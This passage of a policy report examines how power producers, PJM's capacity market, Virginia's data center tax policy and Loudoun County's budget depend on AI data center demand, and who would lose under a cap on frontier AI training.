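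State support also crosses party lines. Michigan, under a Democratic governor, gave Palisades $300 million. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, wrote to PJM to help Crane get an early grid connection, according to a Constellation press release. E&E News' *Google, NextEra strike deal to restart Iowa nuclear plant* reported that Iowa's Republican governor, Kim Reynolds, backs Duane Arnold. All three had reasons to want a reactor back that had little to do with AI, including jobs and steady power.

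The plants should support more permanent jobs per megawatt than the data centers they will supply. The Energy Department expects Duane Arnold to create nearly 1,500 construction jobs and support more than 450 permanent ones, or about 0.7 permanent jobs per megawatt. Meta's Hyperion campus would have 0.2 per megawatt if Meta keeps its promise of 1,000 jobs at 5 GW. At Crane, more than 400 employees and members of building trades unions attended a rally with Shapiro and Microsoft executives. Constellation organized the event and employed many of the people there, so the turnout shows that the workforce is easy to mobilize but is weaker evidence of support among the wider public.

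Opinion near the plants is more divided. Three Mile Island's other reactor partly melted down in 1979. Residents raised concerns about Crane at a July 2026 public meeting on emergency planning, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026). In Iowa, environmentalists worry about Duane Arnold's age.

Workers and towns near a reactor want it to run and care little who buys the power. They would have the strongest reason to oppose a training cap if it threatened an unfinished restart, as it might at Duane Arnold before 2029. Google is also building a data center in nearby Cedar Rapids and has proposed another close to the plant, according to Corridor Business Journal's *NextEra, Google power purchase agreement propels Duane Arnold restart hopes*, so the same community could lose work on both the restart and the data centers. People around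 Palisades, where cooperatives buy the power, would have little reason to get involved over a cap.

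## Independent power producers and the risk that demand falls short

Crane and Duane Arnold won't sell any electricity before 2027, but independent power producers are already profiting from AI at plants that never closed. Talen Energy, the majority owner of the 2.5 GW Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, has agreed to sell Amazon up to 1,920 MW of its output until 2042. Producers sell much of their remaining output at market prices, which have risen sharply in PJM, partly because PJM expects many more data centers. If that demand fell short, Amazon would still owe Talen for the power it agreed to buy, but the prices producers receive for output sold on the market could fall.

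### Talen's contract with Amazon

Talen's first deal with Amazon covered 300 MW for a campus next to the Susquehanna plant, which would supply the campus directly rather than through the public grid. Talen then tried to expand these sales, but FERC rejected the necessary change to the plant's grid agreement in November 2024, Utility Dive reported. According to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a common objection to direct connections is that they take a cheap plant away from the market that serves everyone else, which could raise prices.

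In June 2025 Talen Energy and Amazon switched to an ordinary grid connection and a much larger contract, worth $18 billion over 17 years according to Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*. Talen is Amazon's retail supplier, and the local utility, PPL Electric Utilities, delivers the power. This arrangement doesn't need FERC's approval, according to Energy Central's *Talen to sell Amazon 1.9 GW from Susquehanna nuclear plant*. Talen can also deliver the power to other Amazon sites in Pennsylvania, so Amazon could still use it if a training cap emptied the campus next to the plant.

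The contract calls for deliveries of 840 to 1,200 MW in 2029 and 1,680 to 1,920 MW in 2032. The lower figures are presumably Amazon's minimum purchases. If so, Amazon must buy at least twice as much in 2032 as in 2029, even if it stops building data centers. The 2032 minimum would be 88% of the full 1,920 MW, slightly above the 85% in AEP Ohio's tariff.

The $18 billion assumes that Amazon takes the full quantity. Talen hasn't published a price per megawatt-hour, but the total gives a rough idea:

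largest possible delivery = 1,920 MW × 8,760 hours × 17 years = 286 million MWh

lowest possible average price = $18 billion ÷ 286 million MWh = $63 per MWh

The true average must be higher because deliveries start well below 1,920 MW. If deliveries rise steadily to 1,200 MW in 2029 and 1,920 MW in 2032, the average is about $75.

Constellation and Vistra have signed even longer contracts to sell the output of running reactors. Constellation's contract with Meta covers all 1,121 MW of the Clinton plant in Illinois for 20 years from June 2027, when a state subsidy that has kept the plant open expires. Vistra agreed in January 2026 to sell Meta 2,176 MW from the Perry and Davis-Besse plants in Ohio, also for 20 years. Meta will buy another 433 MW that Vistra plans to add by upgrading those two plants and Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. The companies didn't announce prices or exit terms, so it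 is hard to tell whether these contracts protect the seller better than Talen's.

The upgrades are riskier for Vistra than the rest of the deal because, as with a restart, it has to spend money before it can sell the extra power. Constellation faces the same risk with the expansions whose power it plans to sell to Google and Amazon.

### Contracted and uncontracted output

Suppose a producer owns two identical 1,000 MW reactors that run at 93% of capacity. A technology company buys all the output of one for $75 per megawatt-hour, a price that includes capacity. The producer sells the other's energy on the market for $50 per megawatt-hour when demand is strong and $35 after a slump. For that second reactor, it also receives capacity payments, which pay plants for being available. These are $325 per megawatt-day before the slump, which is PJM's latest price, and $28.92 after it, which was PJM's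 price for 2024–25.

| Yearly revenue | Strong demand | After a slump | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, buyer takes everything | $611 million | $611 million | None |
| Contract, buyer drops to an 87.5% minimum | $611 million | $572 million | −6% |
| Market sales | $526 million | $296 million | −44% |

The contract doesn't remove the risk entirely. The buyer could become insolvent, though that seems unlikely with Amazon or Meta. A training cap might also lead to the same argument about changes in the law as it would under AEP Ohio's tariff. In addition, the contract prevents the producer from charging more if power becomes even scarcer.

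Nearly half of the lost market revenue in the example, $108 million, comes from the capacity payment. That payment depends on a demand forecast PJM makes years in advance, so a producer can lose it before any data center closes.

### How PJM turns a load forecast into a price

PJM normally holds its main capacity auction three years before the year in which plants have to be available. The latest one, in July 2026, was for the year starting in June 2028. PJM first forecasts the peak demand and adds a safety margin. It then converts the result into accredited capacity, which counts each plant at less than its maximum output to allow for the risk that it fails when needed. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives a factor of 0.9401 that combines both adjustments, and the resulting requirement implies a forecast peak of 165,954 MW:

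required capacity = 165,954 MW × 0.9401 = 156,013 MW

Adding a 1,000 MW data center to the forecast adds 940 MW to the requirement, whether or not anyone builds it. Plant owners then state the lowest payment they would accept. PJM compares their offers with a demand curve, on which the price rises as capacity becomes scarce relative to the requirement. Every selected plant gets the same price, even if its owner would have accepted much less.

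A higher demand forecast hardly changes the price when there is plenty of capacity, but it can make the price jump when capacity is short, because few developers can build a power plant in two or three years.

| Year (June to May) | Price per MW-day | Price without the cap, simulated | Total at the auction price | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | No cap | $2.2 billion | 20.4% |
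| 2025–26 | $269.92 | No cap | $14.7 billion | 18.5% |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $529.80 in most areas | $16.4 billion | 14.9% |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | $554.72 in most areas | $16.4 billion | 14.7% |

PJM and the states' governors agreed to limit the price in four auctions. In the third, held in July, the price hit the upper limit and PJM still fell 6,831 MW short of its requirement, according to a PJM press release (2026). PJM estimates that the total cost would have been $13.3 billion higher without the limit, assuming owners had made the same offers.

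The four auctions also have a lower price limit, which was $175 in July, six times the 2024–25 price. This gives a producer with no contract some protection if the forecast collapses, but only for the years those auctions cover. The last auction, for 2029–30, is scheduled for December 2026.

Producers would also have time before their capacity revenue fell. If a training cap took effect in 2027, PJM would already have set most capacity payments up to May 2029, and customers would still have to make them, but energy prices could fall much sooner.

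Beyond that, the cap would have to remove a lot of expected demand to return prices to their 2024 level. PJM's 2026 forecast has the summer peak rising from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030 and 222 GW in 2036, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. A cap that removed a quarter of the growth to 2030 would cut the forecast 2030 peak by about 7 GW, which would still leave it 10 GW above the peak PJM used in July, when it was already short of power plants.

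### The producer's gain is the household's cost

At $325 per megawatt-day, a plant with 1,000 MW of accredited capacity earns about $119 million a year for being available, compared with $11 million at the 2024–25 price. If the plant has no contract that fixes its income, the extra $108 million goes to its owner. Electricity suppliers pay this money and pass the cost on to homes and businesses.

The $16.4 billion comes to about $245 for each of the 67 million people in PJM's territory. Households pay less than this on average because businesses pay a large part of the total, and PJM points out that suppliers with their own plants or private contracts don't pay the auction price on all their capacity.

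Little of the money is going to new plants. New plants and upgrades supplied 525 MW of the 138,318 MW that PJM bought in July, so at the auction price they would receive about $62 million of the $16.4 billion. The rest goes to existing plants and to customers who agree to cut their use at peak times. Some of it may keep an old plant from closing, but much of it is a windfall for owners whose plants would have run anyway.

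Lahvis and colleagues write that high prices haven't led to more construction because turbines are scarce, permits are slow, and developers don't know how many data centers will open or which rules PJM will change next. An auction that guarantees the price for only one year doesn't help much with a plant that takes decades to pay off. So for now, a slump in AI would lower the prices most PJM producers receive rather than leave them with new plants they can't use.

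PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates data centers' share of the cost by calculating what the auctions would have cost without them. Its president, Joseph Bowring, attributes $6.3 billion of the July total, or 38%, to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). For the last four auctions together, he attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, to them. The $6.3 billion comes to $94 per person, on the same basis as above.

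Most of this cost comes from data centers that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed about $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction to data centers, including roughly $6.2 billion to ones not yet built. A training cap could therefore reduce producers' income, and eventually household bills, once PJM removed the canceled campuses from its forecast, even if existing data centers kept running.

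Capacity is only one part of wholesale costs, so data centers' share of the total is smaller. They accounted for 9% of PJM's wholesale costs in the first part of 2026 (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Total wholesale costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion.

Some analysts question the monitor's emphasis on data centers. Beer and colleagues, who work for the consultancy E3, attribute about half of the price jump between the 2024–25 and 2025–26 auctions to load growth and the rest to changes in the auction rules, plant closures and other causes. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) go further in *Full of Cold Air*. They rebuilt PJM's planning model for the research firm SemiAnalysis and estimate that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

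These estimates don't have to add up to 100%. In a market this tight, removing any one of several causes could lower the price a lot, so each can look responsible for most of the increase. The monitor's figures are useful for estimating what would happen if data center demand disappeared, but less useful for assigning blame.

### Whether data centers raise household rates

Studies of the whole country are much more favorable to data centers than the PJM figures. Berkeley Lab compared average retail electricity prices in each state from 2019 to 2025. Prices generally fell in the states where electricity use grew fastest, including North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska, and rose where use declined. This is because growth lets a utility spread the fixed cost of its grid over more sales. The exception was PJM, where Berkeley Lab found that data centers were one of several causes of higher capacity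 prices.

Researchers at Georgia Tech studied rates in a subset of US counties after the first data center arrived and found a small average increase. This design is better suited to finding an effect than a comparison of states, but a county's first data center may not be a good guide to the effects of today's gigawatt campuses.

Beer and colleagues describe both of these in their review of 11 studies, which concludes that there is no quantitative evidence that other customers have subsidized data centers in the past. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the review and read it before publication. Several of the studies also have close links to E3 or to the industry:

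| Study | Method | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 on four Amazon sites | Compared each site's payments with the utility's extra cost of serving it | Amazon | An average surplus of $3.4 million per site |
| E3 on Virginia | Studied whether data centers shift costs to homes and small businesses | Virginia's legislative audit commission | No past or present shift |
| E3 on PJM's capacity price | Divided the 2025–26 price jump among its causes | The Data Center Coalition | About 50% from load growth |

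The PJM result is probably the most credible of the three, because the funder had no reason to want it.

The review also relies on a chart by the consulting firm Bates White, in which Texas and Virginia had some of the largest increases in load and the smallest increases in price. But the chart ends in 2024, and customers only started paying the first of PJM's very high capacity prices in June 2025. Developers also prefer places with cheap power, which complicates comparisons between states. Wildfire costs and gas prices also explain much of what happened to prices in California and New York, as the review acknowledges.

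The disagreement is partly about the word "subsidize". A data center that pays the full capacity price for every megawatt it uses isn't subsidized, but it can still raise the price everyone else pays, just as new residents can raise rents in a town while paying their own rent in full. The Amazon study tests whether a data center covers the utility's cost of serving it, so its result could be reassuring even where data centers had made power much more expensive.

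The effect on households therefore depends heavily on the kind of market. In New Jersey, where suppliers buy capacity through PJM, average electricity bills rose by about 17% to 20% in 2025, which Lahvis and colleagues attribute partly to capacity prices. They also consider data centers the main cause of the current risk of shortages. A training cap could benefit households there once the capacity auctions used lower demand forecasts, but households in Louisiana might have to pay for idle gas plants after the same cap.

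### The emergency procurement

In January 2026 the Trump administration and a bipartisan group of governors urged PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power plants, Latitude Media reported. The normal auction had just fallen about 6,500 MW short. PJM responded with a plan to buy enough capacity to fill the gap and to pay for it for up to 15 years. The gap grew to 6,831 MW in July.

FERC accepted much of the plan on September 29 but suspended it for five months. Its main concern was how PJM would divide the costs, according to *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026). PJM (2026) filed an amended version on October 29. Bidding would open on March 1, 2027, with results on May 10. PJM would pay up to an average of $555 per megawatt-day, 71% more than the July auction price. It would charge each area according to how much its data centers and other large loads are expected to grow between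 the summer of 2026 and 2028–29.

For a producer, the length of the contract matters as much as the price. A new plant that won a 15-year contract would keep receiving capacity payments even if the data centers it was built for never opened. The companies that supply retail customers would owe those payments for the whole term, even if they left PJM. State rules would determine whether they could pass the charges on to households. PJM has acknowledged that its plan relies on states to protect retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

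In *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026), written before PJM amended its plan, the market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, objected that other customers would ultimately pay if an expected data center didn't materialize. It wants new data centers to sign 15-year contracts directly with new power plants, with no claim on anyone else if either side fails. Data centers without such contracts would have to accept having their power cut when supplies ran short.

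The monitor would also take future data centers out of the regular auctions. That would be good for households, but the owners of existing plants would lose much of the extra income that the forecasts have brought them. They have the same financial reason to oppose this proposal as to oppose a training cap.

Meanwhile, the shortage itself may be disappearing. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. At the maximum price, that would reduce the yearly cost from about $1.4 billion to $128 million:

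6,800 MW × $555 × 365 days = $1.38 billion

630 MW × $555 × 365 days = $128 million

A drop of more than 90% within a few months, without any treaty, is a good reason to doubt the original forecasts. AEP Ohio's queue shrank similarly once developers had to commit money. The drop also means existing producers may have less protection against falling demand than the July auction suggested. When PJM was 6,831 MW short, the price would probably have stayed at the limit even if a gigawatt or two of expected demand had disappeared. If PJM is only 630 MW short, a similar loss could create a surplus and start to push the price down.

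In November the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay the December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. They said going ahead could unnecessarily cost consumers billions of dollars (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

### What investors think

Investors seem to regard the large nuclear producers as a bet on AI. On August 18, 2026, Constellation's shares fell by about 4%, and those of the reactor developers Oklo and NuScale by about 6%. Scott (2026), in *Nuclear Power Stocks Sink*, attributes the declines to doubts about AI spending, after Anthropic reported lower revenue than some investors had hoped and the Wall Street Journal counted about $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments at nine technology companies, largely for AI. Some of those commitments are power purchase agreements, which protect producers but also give investors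 a reason to worry about the technology companies that signed them.

Interest rates also rose that day, which makes a nuclear plant's distant profits less valuable. But utility shares as a group went up, even though higher rates usually hurt them too. This suggests that investors were worried about AI demand in particular and expected a shortfall to hurt Constellation more than an ordinary utility.

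Constellation's shares fell again on November 17, by more than 3.5%, while traders waited for Nvidia's quarterly results and Anthropic's stock market debut (Morningstar, *Utilities Down on AI Demand Doubts*, 2026). Neither event would directly change what Constellation earned from its existing contracts. The shares probably fell because their price also reflects investors' hopes for contracts the company hasn't signed and for market prices that stay high into the 2030s.

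Two bad days for the shares are weak evidence, since shares move by 4% for many reasons. Constellation's shares were down 21% for the year by August 18, even though the company had beaten analysts' expectations for second-quarter profit. If the shares can fall that far while profits are rising, a training cap could cost Constellation's shareholders a lot of money long before it reduced the company's revenue.

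## Virginia's sales-tax exemption and its new tax on data center electricity

Northern Virginia has more data center capacity than any other market in the world and over twice as much as Beijing, which ranks second, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). The state encouraged this growth by exempting data centers' servers from sales tax, which now costs state and local governments almost $2 billion a year. In 2026 the state Senate tried to end the exemption. The legislature eventually kept it but began taxing the electricity that data centers use, so the state budget now depends partly on their continued operation.

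### What data centers can buy tax-free

Virginia adopted the current exemption in 2010. The state had been an early center of the internet industry but was losing projects to North Carolina and other states by the late 2000s, Walczak writes in *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes.

The exemption covers servers, routers, cooling equipment and backup generators, including later upgrades and replacements. It doesn't cover the building itself or separately sold software. Other buyers pay at least 5.3% on such equipment, and 6% or more in regions with an additional sales tax.

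To qualify for the exemption, a data center operator generally has to invest $150 million, create 50 jobs that pay at least 1.5 times the local average wage, and sign an agreement with the state's economic development agency. In economically distressed areas, $75 million and 10 jobs are enough. A large AI campus easily exceeds the investment minimum. Meta's planned $27 billion for Hyperion, for example, would be 180 times the standard $150 million.

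The exemption expires on June 30, 2035, but operators that invest more and create more jobs can extend it to 2040 or 2050 (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). JLARC found that companies compare the costs of possible sites over 15 to 20 years, so the 2035 date already affects where they build.

### Why the cost estimates differ

Published estimates of the exemption's cost vary widely, mainly because some count only the state's share of the lost sales tax. The state's rate is 4.3%, and the rest of the tax goes to local and regional governments.

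| Fiscal year (ends June 30) | State and local cost | State cost only |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $929 million | $683 million |
| 2024 | $1.29 billion | About $1.0 billion |
| 2025 | $1.94 billion | About $1.3 billion |

The state and local totals for 2024 and 2025 come from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). They average $1.62 billion, close to the projected annual cost of $1.6 billion that the Associated Press reported in March 2026. Operators supply these figures, and the state doesn't check them.

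Axios' *Watchdog* (2025) puts the state's share of the cost at $1 billion in 2024. The 2025 figure of about $1.3 billion is an inference that assumes JLARC didn't revise its figures for earlier years. JLARC put the state's cost at $2.73 billion for the four years to 2024, and its November 2026 estimate implies about $4.06 billion for the five years to 2025.

When legislators renewed the exemption in 2016, its forecast cost for 2021 was $56.6 million, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia data center tax exemption*. The institute, a critic of the exemption, says the cost has since grown to 900 times that forecast, but $1.94 billion is about 34 times the forecast. The institute also cites a JLARC finding that five companies received 82% of the benefit.

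### What the state gets back

JLARC estimated in 2024 that each dollar of state tax that Virginia gave up through the data center exemption brought in 48 cents of other state revenue, such as income tax from construction workers, compared with 41 cents for the average Virginia incentive. Only grants created more jobs per dollar than the exemption, according to Cardinal News' *State study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd-best incentive* (2026).

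A new JLARC study in November 2026 cut the estimated return to 22 cents per $1 of tax break. It found that data centers saved an average of $811.5 million a year in state tax from fiscal 2021 through 2025, while the activity that the exemption attracted generated $179.4 million (Potomac Local News, *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1*, 2026). The estimated number of jobs per $1 million also fell, from 84 to 29, according to Scott's report on the study for a radio station (*JLARC*, 2026).

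Expensive AI chips, which come from outside Virginia, may explain some of the drop, but equipment made up 68% of data center investment in fiscal 2025, the same share as in 2021–23. A change in JLARC's method could also be part of the reason.

The state's economic development agency estimates a much higher return. Using a model published in the tax department's report, it predicts $5.3 billion in state and local revenue over five years from data centers that saved $3.2 billion, or $1.70 for every dollar they saved. But 68% of that revenue goes to local governments, mostly as property tax. The state would receive $1.7 billion and give up about $2.3 billion, so it would get back 74 cents for every dollar it gave up. The agency also assumes that existing data centers might close without tax-free replacement equipment, so it counts keeping their jobs as a benefit of the exemption.

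The exemption therefore costs the state more than it brings in on all three estimates, assuming every dollar of forgone tax is a real loss. That assumption depends on whether the data centers would have come to Virginia without the exemption.

### Whether the data centers would have come anyway

In 2019 JLARC estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. The tax department's report still uses this figure and notes that a more recent JLARC analysis put the share as high as 100%. If 90% is right, the state could not have collected most of the tax it appears to be losing, because the equipment would have gone to another state.

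Georgia's official evaluation made almost the opposite assumption, concluding that 70% of data center construction there would have happened without the tax break, according to The Augusta Press' *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*.

The choice between these assumptions can reverse the case for repeal. Suppose the 22 cents in JLARC's latest estimate rests on the 90% figure. For each dollar of forgone state tax, the effect of repeal on state revenue would be:

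change in revenue = share that stays − 0.22 × (1 − share that stays) ÷ 0.9

| Investment that stays after repeal | Sales tax gained | Other state revenue lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Virginia's assumption) | 10¢ | 22¢ | −12¢ |
| 20% | 20¢ | 20¢ | About zero |
| 40% | 40¢ | 15¢ | +25¢ |
| 70% (Georgia's estimate) | 70¢ | 7¢ | +63¢ |

Repealing the exemption would raise state revenue if more than about a fifth of the investment stayed in Virginia. The exemption cost the state $1.3 billion in 2025. At that level, repeal would raise revenue by about $800 million a year under Georgia's assumption about how much investment would stay, and reduce it by about $160 million under Virginia's. Neither figure includes the property tax that counties would lose if data centers went elsewhere.

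The 90% figure looks too high for 2026 because it dates from before the AI boom, when electricity was easier to get. JLARC calculated in 2024 that the exemption saves $9 million to $15.5 million on a data center costing $250 million to $325 million, or roughly 4% to 5%. A company short of computing power might well pay that to open a year earlier. But every state bordering Virginia has an exemption, and the two big markets without one, in California and northern New Jersey, are small for their locations. Georgia's 70% may therefore be too high for a state that ends its exemption while its neighbors keep theirs.

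Walczak argues that the exemption is not a subsidy. Economists generally want sales tax to fall on what consumers buy, because businesses pass on a tax on their equipment through higher prices, which are then taxed again. Walczak counts 46 states that either have no sales tax or automatically exempt manufacturing machinery, but only 38 that either have no sales tax or exempt new data center equipment, usually with conditions.

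This is a good argument for treating servers like factory machines, and it makes "corporate giveaway" a poor description. But it doesn't help a legislature decide how to replace $1.3 billion a year. Walczak's warning about the damage from repeal is also less convincing for AI, because it relies on a model of a $1 billion data center with yearly revenue of $220 million. If 68% of that investment went into H100 chips at 2025 prices, renting them all out at $2 an hour would bring in about $380 million a year.

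### The 2026 budget fight

Early in 2026 the Virginia Senate voted to end the exemption before 2035. Twenty-one Democrats and seven Republicans voted in favor, according to *Virginia has a data center boon* (Diaz and Levy, 2026). Louise Lucas, the Democrat who chairs the Senate's finance committee, wanted the money for things like teachers' raises, health insurance and child care.

House Democrats and Democratic Governor Abigail Spanberger disagreed. Spanberger's office was wary of breaking the state's commitments to companies that had already invested. The Data Center Coalition said the tax would "effectively halt investment". Richard Stuart, a Republican senator, didn't believe repeal would slow construction at all.

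The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers lobbied alongside the industry. A representative of an electrical workers' union in Northern Virginia told JLARC that demand from data centers had helped its apprenticeship program grow from 300 people per course to 500. A union that trains workers for a growing industry has reason to fear a slowdown, even if every existing data center stays open.

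The dispute kept legislators from passing a budget in the regular session. In June they were still arguing over how early repeal would affect Virginia's reputation with business, as Khalil (2026) reported in *Virginia's business reputation at the center of state budget impasse*. The House offered to keep the exemption, drop proposed environmental standards and set up a data center commission, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs*. A new forecast raised expected state revenue by $1.5 billion over three years, which probably made a compromise easier.

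Lucas and House Appropriations Committee chair Luke Torian then agreed to keep the exemption and tax data centers' electricity (Aton, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, 2026). The legislature passed the budget on June 22, eight days before the deadline. Spanberger said the tax would make the industry pay "its fair share" (Bloomberg Tax, *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers*, 2026).

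### A tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour

From July 1, 2026, to June 30, 2028, data center operators pay a tax of $0.011 per kilowatt-hour they use, capped at $600 million a year across all operators. Utilities generally add the tax to their bills and pass the money to the state. Operators that generate their own power have to report their use and pay the state directly, so they can't avoid the tax by installing gas turbines.

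For a data center with a peak of 100 MW and a load factor of 80%:

yearly use = 100,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 80% = 700.8 million kWh

yearly tax = 700.8 million × $0.011 = $7.7 million

The exemption probably saves the same site about three times what the new tax costs it. Under the Grok 4 assumptions in the second section, an H100 with its share of other hardware and cooling draws up to 1.7 kW, so 100 MW would support about 58,700 chips. At roughly $31,000 each, the chips would cost $1.8 billion, and a 6% sales tax on them would be $110 million. If the owner replaced them every five years at the same price, the exemption would save it $22 million a year. After paying the new tax, the owner would still be about $14 million a year better off than with neither the exemption nor the tax.

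The tax is too small to make anyone switch off a busy server. It adds about 1.4 cents an hour to the cost of running an H100 GPU, less than 1% of a $2 hourly rental price.

### How the tax changes Virginia's stake

When a data center buys $1 billion of servers under the exemption, the state gives up $43 million in sales tax. If a training cap stopped the purchase, the state would lose only the indirect revenue from construction and jobs, because the servers are exempt. In its latest study, JLARC estimates that revenue at $179.4 million a year for all the activity that the exemption attracted.

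The new tax also earns the state money every hour the servers run. If the 100 MW site shut down, Virginia would lose $7.7 million a year. Across the state, the tax could bring in up to $600 million, more than three times that indirect revenue. The legislators who wanted data centers to pay more have therefore also increased the state's financial interest in keeping them open.

The $600 million limit weakens this interest. The state reaches it once data centers use 54.5 TWh in a year, or 6.2 GW on average, and further growth brings in no more tax. S&P Global expected data centers in Virginia to reach 16.6 GW in 2026. Even if they used only half of that on average, the tax without a limit would come to about $800 million, so their consumption could fall by a quarter before the state lost any money. JLARC's older figure of about 5 GW for 2024 implies tax of about $390 million at an 80% load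 factor, so this margin may be smaller or nonexistent.

A cap on frontier training might not reduce electricity consumption in Virginia much. JLARC notes that cloud services often need to be near their users, which favors Northern Virginia, while AI training can take place far from cities. A cap would probably do more harm to the prospects of remote counties that could compete for training campuses. A halt to construction would hurt the state's economy more than a training cap, since most of the benefits JLARC found come from construction, but Virginia would still collect the electricity tax from existing sites.

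The electricity tax expires in 2028, although the legislature could extend it. By December 15, 2026, a legislative subcommittee must recommend ways to raise more revenue from the data center industry. The House and Senate were still at odds in October, when Vivian Watts, chair of the House Finance Committee, called the industry a "Trojan horse" and added, "We have leverage we never had before" (Kutner, 2026, *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting on data center*).

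### Other states

Lawmakers in at least 11 states proposed limiting or ending data center tax breaks in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States reconsider data center tax breaks as costs soar, public opposition grows*. Ohio and Illinois have stopped approving new tax breaks. Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio, a Republican, announced in May that the state would stop considering applications while it studied the industry's growth. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, a Democrat, ordered a pause from July 1 after the legislature failed to act. Neither pause affects companies with existing agreements.

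Washington State did nearly the reverse. Since July 1 it has taxed replacement servers but still exempts equipment for new data centers. This makes sense if an owner is unlikely to abandon a finished building over the tax on its next set of servers, but Virginia's economic development agency assumes that owners might. Diaz and Levy reported that the change would bring in $83 million in its first year. The Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026) found that an exemption for data centers in urban counties had saved companies $42.4 million since 2023, and that the companies reported adding 53 jobs with family-supporting wages. That is $800,000 per job, although the projects also supported nearly 300 temporary construction jobs.

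Alabama's governor also signed a law scaling back the state's incentives. In 2025, Minnesota ended its sales-tax exemption for electricity used by the largest data centers and imposed a fee on their power use, a step similar to Virginia's.

Georgia and Texas have been slower to change course. Georgia's legislature passed a two-year pause on its exemption in 2024, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed it, and a repeal bill followed in 2026. In less than two years, Texas raised its estimate of what its exemption would cost in fiscal 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion. An exemption can therefore become very expensive before a state's legislature has had much chance to reconsider it.

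### Whether states want a way out

Most of these states want better terms from data centers, and few seem to want to drive them out. Virginia's Senate voted to tax servers like other purchases, which would raise money only if companies kept buying them. JLARC suggested in 2024 that the state could use the exemption to get data centers to address problems such as energy use and noise. About 90% of the industry in Virginia claims the exemption, so new conditions on it would affect almost the whole industry there.

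Competition between states makes it hard for any one of them to end its exemption alone, because the next campus may go to a neighbor and the governor may be blamed. An international training cap would ease some of this fear, since a developer couldn't escape it by moving from Virginia to North Carolina. State budget officials might even welcome a slowdown that limited the growth in revenue lost to the exemption, provided existing data centers kept paying other taxes.

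This makes state governments less reliable allies for the industry than the money involved might suggest. Ohio and Illinois have already accepted the risk of losing new projects, and 28 Virginia senators voted to take the same risk. Governors would still hear from construction unions, from companies to which their states had made promises, and from counties, which receive most of the tax that data centers pay. Loudoun County alone expects $1.3 billion from data centers this year (Sowers, 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*), more than twice what the state can collect from its electricity tax.

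## Loudoun County's property-tax revenue and the jobs data centers provide

Loudoun County, in the Virginia suburbs of Washington, D.C., has used its data center taxes to build schools and roads and keep homeowners' tax rates low. Most of the $1.3 billion it expects this year probably comes from a tax on servers, which lose three quarters of their taxable value between the first year and the fourth. The county therefore needs companies to keep buying new servers. A limit on new chips could cut its revenue even if every data center stayed open.

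### What the money pays for

Data centers supply 45% of local taxes in the county's budget for fiscal 2027, which began on July 1, 2026, according to *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a summary by the Loudoun County Preservation and Conservation Coalition, a citizens' group. Other figures are a little lower, probably because they use a different total. *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025), a presentation by the county's head of economic development, put data centers at 38% of general fund revenue, from less than 3% of the county's land. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (October 2026) put their share of tax revenue at almost 40%.

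The coalition's summary shows data center taxes rising by 14% and supplying 69% of all the added tax revenue. On $1.3 billion, that growth is worth about $160 million:

$1.3 billion − ($1.3 billion ÷ 1.14) ≈ $160 million

The county's Board of Supervisors gave the schools the full $105 million increase they requested, bringing the schools' operating budget to $2.1 billion, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. One year's growth in data center taxes would more than cover that increase. Without that growth, supervisors would have had to raise other taxes or give the schools less.

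Homeowners benefit from a lower tax rate. Marketplace reported that Loudoun has cut property taxes by about 30% over the past decade, and the real estate rate is now $0.805 per $100 of assessed value. The average homeowner's bill will still rise by $141 this year because house prices have risen. To offset this increase, supervisors cut the tax rate on cars to $3.09 per $100 and plan to cut it to $2.94 in 2027, but left the rate on data center equipment at $4.15.

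Replacing the county's $1.3 billion in data center revenue through the real estate tax would require raising the rate by at least 45 cents, a 56% increase. The $29 million the county is putting into affordable housing includes the revenue from one cent of the tax rate as well as cigarette taxes, so one cent raises at most $29 million.

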